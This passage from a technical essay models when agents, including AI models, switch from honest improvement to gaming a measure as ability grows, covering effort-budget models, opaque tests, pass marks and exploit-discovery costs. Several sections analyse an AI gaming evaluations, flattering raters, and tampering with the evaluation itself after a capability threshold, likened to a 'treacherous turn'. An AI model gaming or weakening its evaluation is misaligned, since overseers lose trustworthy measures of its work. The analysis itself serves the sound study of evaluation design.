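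e = (c_G − 0.2)/(c_I·c_G − 0.04)

g = (c_I − 0.2)/(c_I·c_G − 0.04)

as long as both are positive. The table compares this with no interference and with a stronger interference of 0.3. Each cell gives improvement first and gaming second.

| Ability (A) | No interference | Interference 0.2 | Interference 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.7 and 0.7 | 1.7 and 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 and 2.0 | 2.2 and 1.1 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
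| 12 | 3.5 and 3.0 | 2.4 and 1.6 | 3.5 and 0 |
| 15 | 3.9 and 3.8 | 2.3 and 2.0 | 3.9 and 0 |
| 17 | 4.1 and 4.3 | 2.1 and 2.5 | 0 and 4.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 and 5.0 | 0 and 5.0 | 0 and 5.0 |

With an interference of 0.2, improvement peaks near 2.4 at an ability of about 12, then falls to 2.2 at A = 16 and zero at A = 20. At A = 20 the agent does 5 units of gaming, which add 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the cost of the first unit of improvement, equal to the whole reward for that unit. Most of the fall happens as ability rises by a quarter, from 16 to 20, but it is continuous, so a tester could trace it using agents with closely spaced abilities.

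The result depends on interference not shrinking with ability. Here it stays at 0.2 while the other two costs fall, so it matters more as ability grows. This could be realistic if the two activities compete for something ability does not expand, such as access to a single computer. But abler agents may also be better at switching between activities. If interference is instead 0.8·√(c_I·c_G), which is also 0.2 at A = 16 but shrinks along with the other costs, improvement peaks at about 2.6 near A = 8 and lasts until about A = 39.

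### When a true jump appears

A cost function is convex if a blend of two plans never costs more than the same blend of their costs. In this example, the cost is convex as long as the interference is no larger than √(c_I·c_G), and that limit falls as ability rises. With an interference of 0.2, the cost stops being convex once ability passes about 21.5. Improvement has already reached zero by then, so the loss of convexity causes no jump.

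At A = 16 the limit on interference is 0.25. If the interference is 0.25 or more, the two activities hinder each other so much by the crossing point that a mixture no longer beats specialising, and the agent switches completely from one plan to another. With an interference of 0.24, improvement still falls continuously, but quickly, from 2.0 at A = 16 to zero at A = 16.7. The single pool of attention also produces a jump, because it lies exactly on the boundary of convexity at every ability.

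In the last column of the table, where interference is 0.3, gaming rises to about 0.6, falls back to zero at an ability of about 11, and stays there until A = 16. It falls because improvement has grown enough to crowd it out. At A = 16, gaming on its own becomes the better plan, and the agent switches to it entirely. A tester who only saw agents below that level might wrongly conclude that greater ability eliminates gaming.

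A jump can also come from a curvature below 1, which Efthymiou and colleagues do not consider. Each further unit of an activity then costs less than the one before, perhaps because the agent learns by practice. Dividing a required score between two activities is therefore wasteful, so the agent does only one of them below A* and only the other above it.

When improving and gaming help each other instead, the agent does more of both. For example, an agent that reads a set of tests closely may understand the task better and also notice the loopholes. If the interference is −0.2, an agent of ability 4 does 2.6 units of improvement and 1.5 of gaming, compared with 2 and 1 when the costs are separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should reward a measured task more strongly when it complements an unmeasured one, and less strongly when it is a substitute. To predict whether stronger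 rewards for a score will hurt quality, an evaluator would therefore have to find out whether gaming hinders honest work or helps it.

### Uncertainty about the scoring rule

Even an agent with constant unit costs may both improve and game if it doesn't know exactly how the evaluator computes the score. Efthymiou and colleagues model a person who estimates each feature's contribution with normally distributed error and wants to pass with at least a certain probability. They give an example in which the lowest-cost plan involves more than one feature.

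Their example has two features with equal costs, equal expected contributions and independent errors. Suppose each feature contributes 1 point per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the person wants a 95% chance of gaining at least 10 points. That confidence level requires subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from the expected gain. One feature alone is then worth about 0.51 points per unit, and the person needs 19.7 units. If the person splits the work equally between the two features, the errors partly cancel, as risks do for an investor who holds shares in two companies instead of one. Each unit is then worth about 0.65 points, and 15.4 units are enough.

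Suppose the two features are improvement and gaming, with the constant unit costs of the running example. Without uncertainty, the agent switches abruptly from improvement to gaming at A = 16. With uncertainty, an agent that only improves can add a first unit of gaming at almost no extra risk, so that unit is worth a full point, while another unit of improvement is worth only 0.51. The agent therefore starts gaming once gaming costs less than about twice as much as improvement, which happens at an ability of about 4. By the same reasoning, it keeps doing some improvement until about A = 62. Uncertainty thus replaces the abrupt switch with a wide range of abilities at which the agent does both, but it also makes agents of ability 5 or 10 game when they otherwise wouldn't.

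The evaluator does much better when only the value of gaming is uncertain. If the agent knows that honest work earns 1 point per unit, while gaming earns 1 on average with the same standard deviation of 0.3, it has nothing to diversify. It treats gaming as worth 0.51 points and still jumps, but at an ability of about 62 instead of 16. If only the value of honest work were uncertain, the agent would jump at about 4.

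Efthymiou and colleagues find the harmful version in their simulations of the health example with p = 2. As patients became less certain which risk factors the score included, they shifted from lifestyle towards direct treatment under all four scoring rules tested. Diet and exercise affect several risk factors, so their effect on the score is subject to the uncertainty about each one. A patient who was content with an even chance of passing did not react to the uncertainty.

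### Deliberately opaque incentives

Some evaluators create this uncertainty on purpose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, mention American law schools that admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores in a published ranking. In response, the publisher planned to disclose less about its method. Ederer and colleagues ask when the benefits of such opacity outweigh its drawbacks.

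In their model, an employee has two tasks and a cost of effort of (e₁ + λ·e₂)²/2, where λ is at least 1. Both tasks draw on a single pool of attention, and the second is λ times as tiring as the first. For other employees, the first task is λ times as tiring as the second. The employer wants a balance of work on both tasks but doesn't know which kind each employee is. If λ is above 1 and pay is a known linear function of the results, no choice of contracts gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

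Under the opaque alternative, a coin toss after the work is done decides which task counts for more. A risk-averse employee who has neglected the less convenient task loses if the coin lands on it, and can insure against this by working on both. In the simplest version, only the task picked by the coin pays, at a rate of 1 per unit of output. If λ = 1.25, the model gives a gap between the two efforts of ln(1.25)/r, where r is the employee's risk aversion. With r = 2, the employee puts 0.26 into the easier task and 0.15 into the harder one. If r is below about 0.5, the employee drops the harder task and takes the gamble.

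The opaque scheme costs the employer money because risk-averse employees want compensation for uncertain pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the employer knows which task each employee prefers, if the employee is not risk-averse enough, or if balance is worth too little to the employer. An opaque contract is better when, for example, employees have only weak preferences between the tasks and the employer doesn't know what they are.

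Both tasks in this model are useful, and "gaming" means neglecting one of them. If the second task is worthless, the evaluator doesn't want agents to split their effort, and rewarding either honest work or tricks at random would only encourage more agents to learn the tricks. Bentham's argument for unseen examinations, which Ederer and colleagues cite, fits the case where both tasks are useful, since a student who can't predict the questions has to study the whole syllabus.

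The argument also requires a risk-averse agent. Training an AI model on its average reward over many attempts gives it no reason to prefer a steady reward to a variable one with the same average. Randomising the weights would then not change how the model divides its effort, and the jump would occur at the same point as with weights fixed at their averages.

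## A larger effort budget and measures that saturate

If ability lowers the costs of improving and gaming in the same proportion, the two unit costs never cross. A more able agent can still start gaming, because a measure may stop responding to improvement. A student who already does well on a test gains few marks from another hour of study and may spend the hour copying homework instead, even though copying has become no easier relative to studying.

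In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent divides a budget of B units of effort among several activities. B can stand for ability if the rates at which effort turns into results stay fixed. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) note in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* that a larger budget has the same effect as making every activity more productive by the same factor. For example, doubling a student's budget is like doubling how much the student gets done in every hour.

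### From effort to score

The evaluator cannot see how the agent spends its effort, only features such as a test score and a homework score. Kleinberg and Raghavan draw the connection as an effort graph, with activities on the left and features on the right. A line from activity j to feature i carries a number α_ji, which is how much one unit of the activity contributes to the feature. The value of feature i is

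F_i = f_i(α_1i·x_1 + α_2i·x_2 + …)

where x_j is the effort spent on activity j. The function f_i always increases, but it may flatten out. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the division of effort with the highest score. The rule has to be monotone, which means that better features never lower the score and that the agent can always increase the score by raising some feature.

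In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet.

| One unit of effort on | Adds to the test | Adds to the homework |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Suppose for now that each score equals the sum of these contributions. Studying is then never the best way to raise just one of the scores. But it raises both, so if the teacher adds the two scores, a unit of studying earns 4 points and a unit of cheating or copying earns 3. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither score has more than twice the weight of the other. If the grade depended only on the test, the student would cheat.

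Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to a review site that ranks restaurants by ratings and visitor numbers. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food improves both figures.

### When some rule can induce studying

Kleinberg and Raghavan test whether any rule can get the student to study by asking how little effort could replace a unit of studying. The substitutability of an activity, κ, is the smallest amount of effort that contributes at least as much to every feature as one unit of that activity. It cannot exceed 1, because a unit of any activity can always replace itself.

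In the example, matching one unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating on the test and 2/3 of a unit of copying on the homework. The total is 4/3 units, more than the one unit of studying, so κ = 1. If studying added only 1 to each score, matching it would take 1/3 of a unit of each, or 2/3 in total, and κ would be 2/3.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some monotone rule can induce the agent to put its whole budget into an activity exactly when κ = 1. If κ is below 1, an agent doing any of the activity could switch to the replacement, keep every feature at least as high and have effort left over. It could use that effort to raise its score, so the original plan was not the best under any monotone rule.

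For κ = 1, the proof uses linear programming duality, which pairs this minimisation problem with a maximisation problem that has the same answer. In the paired problem, each feature gets a weight. The weights are chosen to make studying earn as much as possible, without letting any activity earn more than 1 per unit of effort. The most studying can earn is κ. In the example, a weight of 1/4 on each score lets studying earn 1 and cheating 3/4. When κ is 2/3, studying earns only two thirds as much as cheating, even with the best weights.

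The evaluator gets the weights in the scoring rule by dividing each price by the slope of f_i at the plan it wants the agent to choose. A weighted sum of the features is therefore enough whenever some monotone rule would work.

The definition of κ includes neither B nor the functions f_i, so a larger budget cannot change whether a rule exists that induces studying. But the slopes of the f_i do depend on B. As a measure flattens out, its slope falls, and the evaluator has to give it more weight for added effort to raise the score by the same amount. A rule that makes weak students study can therefore fail to make stronger ones study.

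### A test that flattens out

The test now has diminishing returns. If the contributions to a feature add up to z, the test score is ln(1 + z) and the homework score is still z. The teacher gives the test twice the weight of the homework, so the grade is 2 × test + homework.

For a student who has done s units of studying and nothing else, another unit adds 4/(1 + 2s) to the grade through the test and 2 through the homework. A unit of copying adds 3, so studying and copying add the same amount when 1 + 2s = 4, which gives s = 1.5. Cheating on the test adds 6/(1 + 2s), which is never more than studying adds.

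The student therefore puts all effort into studying up to a budget of 1.5. Studying beyond that would add less than 3, so any extra effort goes into copying.

| Budget (B) | Studying | Copying | Copying's share | Test | Homework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.1 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% | 1.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.4 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75% | 1.4 | 16.5 | 19.3 |

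Copying starts at B = 1.5, although the rule and the exchange rates between activities haven't changed. It grows continuously from zero, but takes up half the budget by the time the budget has doubled to 3. Studying stays at 1.5, so the most able students learn the same amount as those at the onset of copying.

You can't see the change from the grade alone. The points gained from one more unit of effort fall smoothly from 6 to 3 as the budget rises to 1.5, then stay at 3. The change is easier to see in the separate scores, because the test score stops rising while the homework score starts to rise faster. At a homework score of 7.5, the student gets 1.4 on the test, whereas an honest student would get 2.1.

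### Changing the weights

The teacher can restore studying by giving the test more weight. For a student with budget B, the ratio of the test's weight to the homework's must be between (1 + 2B)/2 and 2(1 + 2B). Below that range the student copies some homework, and above it the student cheats on the test.

| Budget (B) | Lowest ratio that works | Highest ratio that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
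| 1.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 26 |

A ratio of 4 would get a student with a budget of 3 to study full-time again. But if a class includes students with budgets of 1 and 6, no ratio works for everyone, since the stronger student needs a ratio of at least 6.5 and the weaker one needs at most 6. With a ratio of 8, the weaker student would put their whole budget into cheating on the test.

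Alon and colleagues study whether one grading rule can work for several kinds of student. In their example, studying adds 4 to both scores for everyone, while cheating adds 9 to the homework score for one kind of student and 9 to the test score for the other. A weighted sum is always enough when there is only one kind of agent, but no weighted sum gets both kinds of student here to study, because each needs more weight on the score they can't cheat on. Grading by the lower of the two scores works for both, since cheating doesn't raise a student's lower score. If studying instead adds 4 to the score a student can't cheat on and only 1 to the other, no monotone rule works for both kinds.

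A non-linear rule also solves the problem of different budgets. The teacher can convert the test score back into z, as e^test − 1, and then add the homework score. Studying now earns 4 points per unit and either kind of cheating earns 3, whatever the budget. But the conversion magnifies errors in the test. An error of 0.1 in the test score changes the grade by about 0.3 for an honest student with a budget of 1, but by about 1.4 for one with a budget of 6.

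If the test has a maximum mark and the student has reached it, f_i no longer increases, so the theorem does not apply. No choice of weights then gives the student a reason to study more, so the teacher needs a harder test.

### When no single rule works

If studying adds only 1 to each score and cheating still adds 3, κ is 2/3 and no budget is large enough to help. Repeating the assessment can help, because the student keeps what they learn but has to cheat again each time. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) shows that equal weights can get this student to study when there are three or more rounds. Suppose there are three rounds and each score has a weight of one half. A unit of studying adds 1 point in the current round and in each later one, for a total of 3 points if done in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the last. A unit of cheating adds 1.5 points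 in the current round only. The student therefore studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the last.

An evaluator may also want two useful activities at once. Suppose each unit of effort adds 3 to an essay score if spent on reading, 3 to a problem-solving score if spent on practice, or 2 to both scores if spent on a trick. The evaluator can induce reading by rewarding only the essay, or practice by rewarding only the problems. But half a unit each of reading and practice adds 1.5 to both scores, and the trick does the same with only 0.75 of a unit. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend κ to sets of activities, and this pair has a κ of 0.75.

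Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, apply the effort-budget model to language models, treating the computation a language model may use while answering as its budget. They confirm that a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can obtain without changing their possible proportions. The designer can get around this limit by running several copies of the language model with different instructions. For instance, one copy could read and another practise, and the designer could combine their work.

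They also allow for limits on what a model can produce, and greater ability might loosen those limits as well as enlarge the budget. In one of their examples, honest work adds 0.2 to each of two features, and each of two tricks adds 1 to one feature. The model can't do more units of tricks than of honest work. Without this limit, no rule would induce honest work. With it, a model rewarded for one feature spends half its budget on honest work because the trick depends on it. Suppose an abler model could do t units of tricks for every unit of honest work. The honest share would then be 1/(1 + t), falling gradually from 50% at t = 1 to 10% at t = 9. This decline would result from the looser limit rather than a larger budget.

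### Quality that the evaluation does not measure

Wang and Huang consider an evaluation that leaves out part of quality altogether. Their agent divides its budget B among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation measures only K. The evaluator values dimension i at w_i, and the evaluation rewards measured dimensions at r_i. The agent acts as if its weights were

λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i for a measured dimension

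(1 − λ)·w_i for an unmeasured dimension

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the evaluator's real aims.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the evaluator would want, and puts in strictly less whenever both amounts are positive. They also prove that overall quality is lower than the same budget could have achieved. Effort moves away from the unmeasured dimensions because the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight is lowest for them. Both results hold for any budget, as long as λ is above zero and K is below N.

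For example, take two dimensions that matter equally, with w = 1 for both, r = 1 for the measured one and λ = 0.5. The agent gives the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If e units of effort produce √e units of quality, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension and 20% into the other. Overall quality is about 5% lower than under an even split, which is the best allocation.

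The theorem does not determine whether the neglect gets worse as B grows. In this example, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 at every budget. If the quality produced is ln(1 + e) instead, the agent ignores the unmeasured dimension until B = 1. Beyond that, the dimension's share of effort rises towards a third, so more able agents neglect it less.

The theorem also applies more to neglect than to gaming, because effort on a measured dimension raises quality, even if the evaluator would have preferred that effort to go elsewhere.

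Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight a distortion index, and suggest calculating it for each dimension before releasing a model. If human raters prefer pleasant answers to accurate ones, for instance, the index will be high for pleasing the user, and flattery is likely. Like κ, the index does not depend on B. An agent can over-invest in a measured dimension even when that dimension's index is below 1, although Wang and Huang say it always under-invests there. With two dimensions, any effort the agent withholds from the unmeasured one has to go into the measured one, even if the measured one's index is 0.9.

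This model fixes the set of measured dimensions, but an evaluator might do better by keeping it uncertain. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a developer that knows of useful tasks the evaluator has never thought of, and proves that no fixed, published set of tests can then guarantee the best outcome. If the evaluator instead draws a test at random from a private set, the developer works on every task it believes might be in the set, including some that are not. Unlike the opaque contracts of Ederer and colleagues, this doesn't require risk aversion, because the developer maximises its average score over a wider range of tasks. Drawing from a private set helps against neglect, since work on any of the tasks is useful, but it doesn't protect against worthless tricks that work on all of them.

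The secrecy also protects the evaluator less as more tests are revealed. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper bound on the evaluator's loss grows in proportion to n/(n + F), where n is the number of tests revealed so far and F is the total number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and 10 tests revealed per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. They conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding new kinds of task.

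### The conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang conjecture that, at a budget they call B*, an agent begins to spend effort on weakening the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. This is gaming in the full sense, because the effort adds nothing to quality. They compare the onset to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In their version, the agent's aims stay the same and only its budget changes.

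The argument compares the return on the next unit of effort when it goes to productive work and when it goes to tampering. When the budget is small, the first units of productive work are worth more than tampering. When the budget is large, diminishing returns have reduced the value of further work, while the return on tampering has grown with B. The two returns must therefore be equal at some budget in between.

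As the model stands, though, the agent has no reason to tamper. The agent's objective gives each measured dimension an extra weight λ·r_i, which the dimension loses when the evaluation stops covering it. In the two-dimensional example with √e, losing that weight would lower the agent's payoff by 37%. The conjecture therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the evaluator gives full credit for work it can no longer assess.

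Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee a threshold either, because the value of further work must also fall below what tampering earns. Suppose e units of work produce e + √e units of quality. Each further unit is then worth less than the last but always more than 1, so an agent that could earn 0.9 per unit by tampering would never start. If it could earn 1.1, it would start at B = 25.

Once those gaps are filled, we can calculate when tampering starts. Suppose the agent earns 2√e from e units of productive work and v·m from m units of tampering, with a total effort budget of e + m = B. The next unit of productive work earns 1/√e and the next unit of tampering earns v. If v = 0.25, these are equal at e = 16, so the agent starts tampering when B exceeds 16. Productive work then stays at 16 units, just as studying stayed at 1.5 in the classroom example, and quality levels off without falling.

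Quality does fall if, as Wang and Huang assume, v grows with the budget. The table compares quality, 2√e, under a constant v of 0.25 and under v = √B/16, which is also 0.25 at B = 16.

| Budget (B) | Work, constant v | Quality, constant v | Work, growing v | Quality, growing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 25 | 16 | 8 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

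The last column is an example of Wang and Huang's capability trap. They conjecture that a trap may appear if the transition is "sufficiently sharp", but here tampering begins continuously. The trap appears because tampering becomes more rewarding as the budget grows, so the agent moves effort out of productive work instead of spending only the surplus on tampering.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, called Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy for the true objective causes a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about that objective. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, the same kind of proxy can lead to better results than the status quo. This supports the general idea that ability can help up to a point and then do harm. It isn't evidence for Wang and Huang's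 mechanism, because the harm comes from pursuing a flawed objective, not from weakening an evaluation.

Diminishing returns alone don't produce a jump. In the examples so far, there is always a single best split of the budget, and it changes continuously with B. If tampering has increasing returns, two splits that are far apart can be equally good. Suppose m units of tampering earn m²/16 instead. The first small amount now earns almost nothing, and the agent does no tampering until B = 9. At that budget, the agent can earn 6 from either 9 units of work or 1 unit of work and 8 of tampering. Just above that budget, the agent switches to the second plan, and quality drops from 6 to 2 while the agent's payoff hardly changes.

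A fixed cost of tampering can have the same effect. Wang and Huang count coverage in whole dimensions, so tampering would have a fixed cost if it achieved nothing until it made an entire dimension impossible to assess.

Their argument also shows only that the two values are equal at some budget, not that they are equal at just one. They say that a full proof would have to show that the net benefit of tampering is monotone in B, which depends on the functions chosen. Their own assumption that coverage declines as agents become abler could break this condition, since lower coverage leaves less for tampering to remove. For example, in the case of growing v, the payoff from tampering could also be proportional to the share of work that the evaluation still covers. If coverage is complete up to B = 32 and then falls as (32/B)², the agent tampers only when B is between 16 and 64. Above 64, the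 evaluation covers less than a quarter of the agent's work, which is too little to make tampering worthwhile.

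## Pass marks and the cost of finding an exploit

Effort can jump if the reward comes all at once, even when the cost of effort rises smoothly. A pass mark creates this kind of reward, as in a driving test, a loan application or a coding task that ends when every test passes. The agent earns nothing for a score below the mark and nothing extra for a score above it.

In the running example with separate quadratic costs, c_I·e²/2 and c_G·g²/2, suppose that passing requires 8 points and is worth 4. The minimum cost of scoring 8 points is 128/(√A·(4 + √A)). Agents below A = 16 do nothing because this cost exceeds 4. At A = 16, the agent jumps from doing nothing to 4 units of improvement and 4 of gaming. Above that, gaming gradually replaces improvement, as it does whenever the required score is fixed, so true quality is highest at A = 16, where passing is only just worth the cost.

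### Who improves and who games near the mark

Everyone in this example starts from zero, but in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Sura Alhanouti and Parinaz Naghizadeh give each person a starting score. The evaluator accepts anyone who reaches the pass mark. A person below the mark chooses whether to do nothing, improve at a fixed cost C_I, or game at a fixed cost C_M. Acceptance is worth 1, so each cost is a fraction of that value. Both actions raise the score by a random amount, which the person learns only after acting. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. For example, someone who wants a loan could improve by repaying debts on time for a while, or game by paying to be listed on a stranger's well-kept credit account.

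People choose the action whose chance of passing exceeds its cost by the most. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that this produces one of three patterns, depending on how much improvement costs. For example, suppose the pass mark is 60. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds 0 to 20 points, with every value equally likely. Improvement adds 10 to 20 points.

If improvement costs 0.3, it is worth trying for anyone within 17 points of the mark, because at that distance it has a 30% chance of success. Gaming is worth trying only within 16 points. From a starting score of 50 upwards, improvement is certain to work and leaves 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Gaming from t points below the mark leaves 0.8 − t/20 on average, which is more than 0.7 only within 2 points, so people that close choose gaming, which costs less but can fail.

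| Cost of improvement | What people do, by starting score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 — nothing — 43 — improve — 58 — game — 60 — nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 — nothing — 44 — game — 46 — improve — 54 — game — 60 — nothing |
| 0.8 | 0 — nothing — 44 — game — 60 — nothing |

The middle row has two separate ranges of gaming. A person who starts at 45 has a 50% chance of passing by improving, which only just covers the cost of 0.5. The same person has a 25% chance of passing by gaming, which costs 0.2 and leaves a small net gain.

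With these numbers, the pattern in the top row holds when improvement costs up to 0.4, the middle one between 0.4 and 0.7, and the bottom one above 0.7. More generally, suppose gaming adds between l_M and u_M points and improvement between l_I and u_I, and that the range for gaming is at least as wide. The two boundaries are then

C_I = (C_M·(u_M − l_M) + u_I − u_M)/(u_I − l_I)

C_I = C_M + (l_I − l_M)/(u_M − l_M)

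If the two ranges are equally wide, the boundaries coincide and the middle pattern disappears.

### When ability raises the starting score

A more capable agent often starts closer to the pass mark, or above it. If ability raises only the starting score, then as ability rises, an agent with an improvement cost of 0.3 jumps from doing nothing to improving, then to gaming, and then back to doing nothing because it already passes. It games at only two points on the scale, so a tester who sampled agents at 50 and 70 would miss the gaming. At a cost of 0.5, gaming appears, disappears and returns before the agent can pass without effort. An increase in gaming at one level of ability therefore doesn't mean that gaming will increase again at the next.

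Ability may lower the costs too. In the top row of the table, the gaming range is 20·(C_I − C_M) points wide. If both costs halve, the range shrinks from 2 points to 1, and people start to improve from 41.5 instead of 43. When an agent chose between two unit costs, reducing both by the same proportion didn't change which was lower. Here the prize is fixed, so the choice near the mark depends on the difference between the costs, not their ratio.

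Raising the pass mark moves the pattern up the scale without changing its shape. If the mark goes from 60 to 70, a person at 59 switches from gaming to improving, while a person at 69, who used to pass without effort, starts gaming. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find a similar pattern when the evaluator chooses the mark. Under their assumptions, an evaluator who anticipates these responses sets a higher mark than one who doesn't. Unqualified people then game less and, if improving is easy enough, improve more, but qualified people game more. Some of these effects can reverse under looser assumptions. For example, if most applicants are unqualified, the evaluator may set the mark so high that fewer of them find improvement worthwhile.

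The result that people game right up to the mark also depends on improvement having a fixed cost, no matter how few points a person needs. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, improvement takes time, people value a later acceptance less, and those close to the mark can reach it quickly with little effort. The cost of gaming equals the gap a person has to fake, and the evaluator never accepts anyone caught gaming. When the mark is high and there is no risk of getting caught, only people near the mark game, as before. With a small risk, only people in a band further down game, because those just below the mark would gain little over improving honestly and would risk an almost certain acceptance. Nobody games once the risk exceeds a certain level.

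Adding the same risk to the numerical case shrinks the gaming range from the other side. If improvement costs 0.3 and the evaluator catches 5% of those who game, only people within about 1 point of the mark still game. At 10%, the range disappears. The two models therefore differ on who stops gaming last, and an evaluator would need to know whether the final few points take real work.

### Do students with better grades cheat more?

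Alhanouti and Naghizadeh suggest that their gamers near the pass mark resemble students who cheat, who they say typically have higher grades. Their source is a web page of cheating statistics, but a larger body of research finds that students who cheat tend to have lower grades. Salgado, Cuadrado and Moscoso (2022), in *Counterproductive Academic Behaviors and Academic Performance*, combined 26 samples with 11,000 students in total and found a correlation of −0.11 between cheating and academic performance, or −0.21 after correcting for measurement error and the limited range of behaviour in the samples. They estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.38 and −0.03 in 80% of settings. Two earlier meta-analyses they cite, mainly of cheating and plagiarism, found correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 with grade averages.

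These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.21 means grades account for only about 4% of the variation in cheating. Character seems to matter more. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020) found the largest reliable effects for impulsivity, morality and a tendency to justify bad behaviour. This fits Frankel and Kartik's view that willingness to cheat is part of a separate gaming ability.

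Some studies do find cheating among strong students. Discover Magazine's *Overachievers are more likely to cheat on tests* describes research on students who altered their answers after an exam and then asked for regrading. They did this on about 2% of all exams, and on 17% of the exams returned for regrading. More than 60% of the cheaters already had over 80%, but we can't conclude that high scorers cheat more without knowing how many of the honest students also had over 80%. International Business Times' *Survey finds cheating among students all GPA levels* describes a survey of students hoping to enter medical, dental and similar schools. The researchers expected the strongest candidates to cheat most, but did not find this.

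So the aside is probably wrong as a general claim about grades. This matters little for the model, which predicts gaming from distance to a pass mark. In the top row of the table, the only people who game start between 58 and 60. They would be among the weaker students in a class where most start above 60, so cheating would go with low grades, but among the strongest in a class where most start below 50. Cheating also changes the grades that researchers compare it with, since it can raise a student's mark on one exam and leave them knowing less for the next. A better test would compare students just below a pass mark with those well below it and those above it, using scores from before anyone had a chance to cheat.

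### A one-off cost of discovery

Effort can also jump when every point is rewarded, if the agent has to find an exploit before it can use one. In the earlier case with separate quadratic costs and a reward of 1 per point, an agent that already knows how to game does g = A/4 units of gaming. These earn A/4 points and cost half as much, so gaming adds A/8 to its payoff. If finding the exploit costs 2, however much the agent then uses it, the search is worthwhile only when A/8 is more than 2, which means A is more than 16. Below that threshold the agent does no gaming, and at the threshold gaming jumps from 0 to 4. Improvement is √A with or without gaming, so it stays at 4 when gaming jumps.

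With the discovery cost, a tester sees no gaming at A = 15 and more than 4 units at A = 17. Gaming would otherwise have grown steadily with ability, starting from the weakest agents. The score doubles at the jump, from 4 to 8, while true quality stays the same, so an evaluator watching the score would notice the jump but could easily mistake it for a breakthrough in honest work. When honest work and gaming drew on a single pool of attention, quality collapsed at the switch, but the score was the same just before and just after it.

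The jump happens at the crossing point only by coincidence. In general, a discovery cost of D produces a jump at A = 8D, from no gaming to 2D units. If D is 8, the agent starts gaming at A = 64, long after the point where a unit of gaming costs less than a unit of improvement. If D is 0.5, it starts at A = 4, where a unit of gaming still costs twice as much. The cost of improvement has no effect on the decision to game, so comparing the two unit costs would give the wrong forecast in both cases.

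More capable agents are probably also better at finding exploits. If the discovery cost is 2/A instead of 2, searching is worthwhile when A/8 is more than 2/A, which happens once A exceeds 4. Gaming then jumps only from 0 to 1, so the lower discovery cost makes the jump both earlier and smaller. A hard limit on which agents can find the exploit makes the jump later and larger. If no agent below A = 40 can find it, however hard it searches, gaming jumps from 0 to 10 at that point. Agents just below the limit would look honest, although they would game heavily if someone showed them the exploit.

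### A discovery cost with a fixed pass mark

When the agent needs a fixed score, an exploit is worth the honest work it saves. Suppose again that passing takes 8 points, but that passing is now worth enough for every agent to try. Passing by improvement alone costs 32/√A. An agent that knows the exploit both improves and games, which saves it 32/(4 + √A).

| Ability (A) | Cost of passing honestly | Saving from the exploit | Choice if discovery costs 4 | Choice if discovery costs 64/A |
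|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6.4 | search | stay honest |
| 4 | 16 | 5.3 | search | stay honest |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | indifferent | indifferent |
| 64 | 4 | 2.7 | stay honest | search |

With a constant discovery cost of 4, weak agents find and use the exploit, while strong ones work honestly because honest work takes them little effort. As ability passes 16, gaming drops from 4 units to zero and improvement rises from 4 to 8. If the discovery cost instead falls in proportion to ability, the switch reverses, so the agent is honest below 16 and games above it, and improvement drops from 8 units to 4.

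The effect of rising ability depends on whether the cost of finding an exploit falls faster than the saving from using it. In the running example, where the cost elasticity of gaming is exactly twice that of improvement, the saving falls throughout. If gaming's elasticity were more than twice improvement's, the saving would first rise and then fall. With a constant discovery cost, only agents of middling ability would then game, or none would if the search always cost more than it saved.

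Constant unit costs also produce a middle range of ability where gaming costs less than improving. Suppose an agent needs 100 points, and finding the exploit costs 4. The agent would get all 100 points from the exploit, so the search adds 0.04 to the cost of each point, just as an expected penalty of 0.04 per unit would. Gaming then costs less only when A is between 25 and 400.

### Gaming that outlasts its cause

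Unlike a penalty, the discovery cost of an exploit applies only once. An agent that knows an exploit can reuse it without searching again, so its behaviour depends on what it has done before as well as on its present ability and reward.

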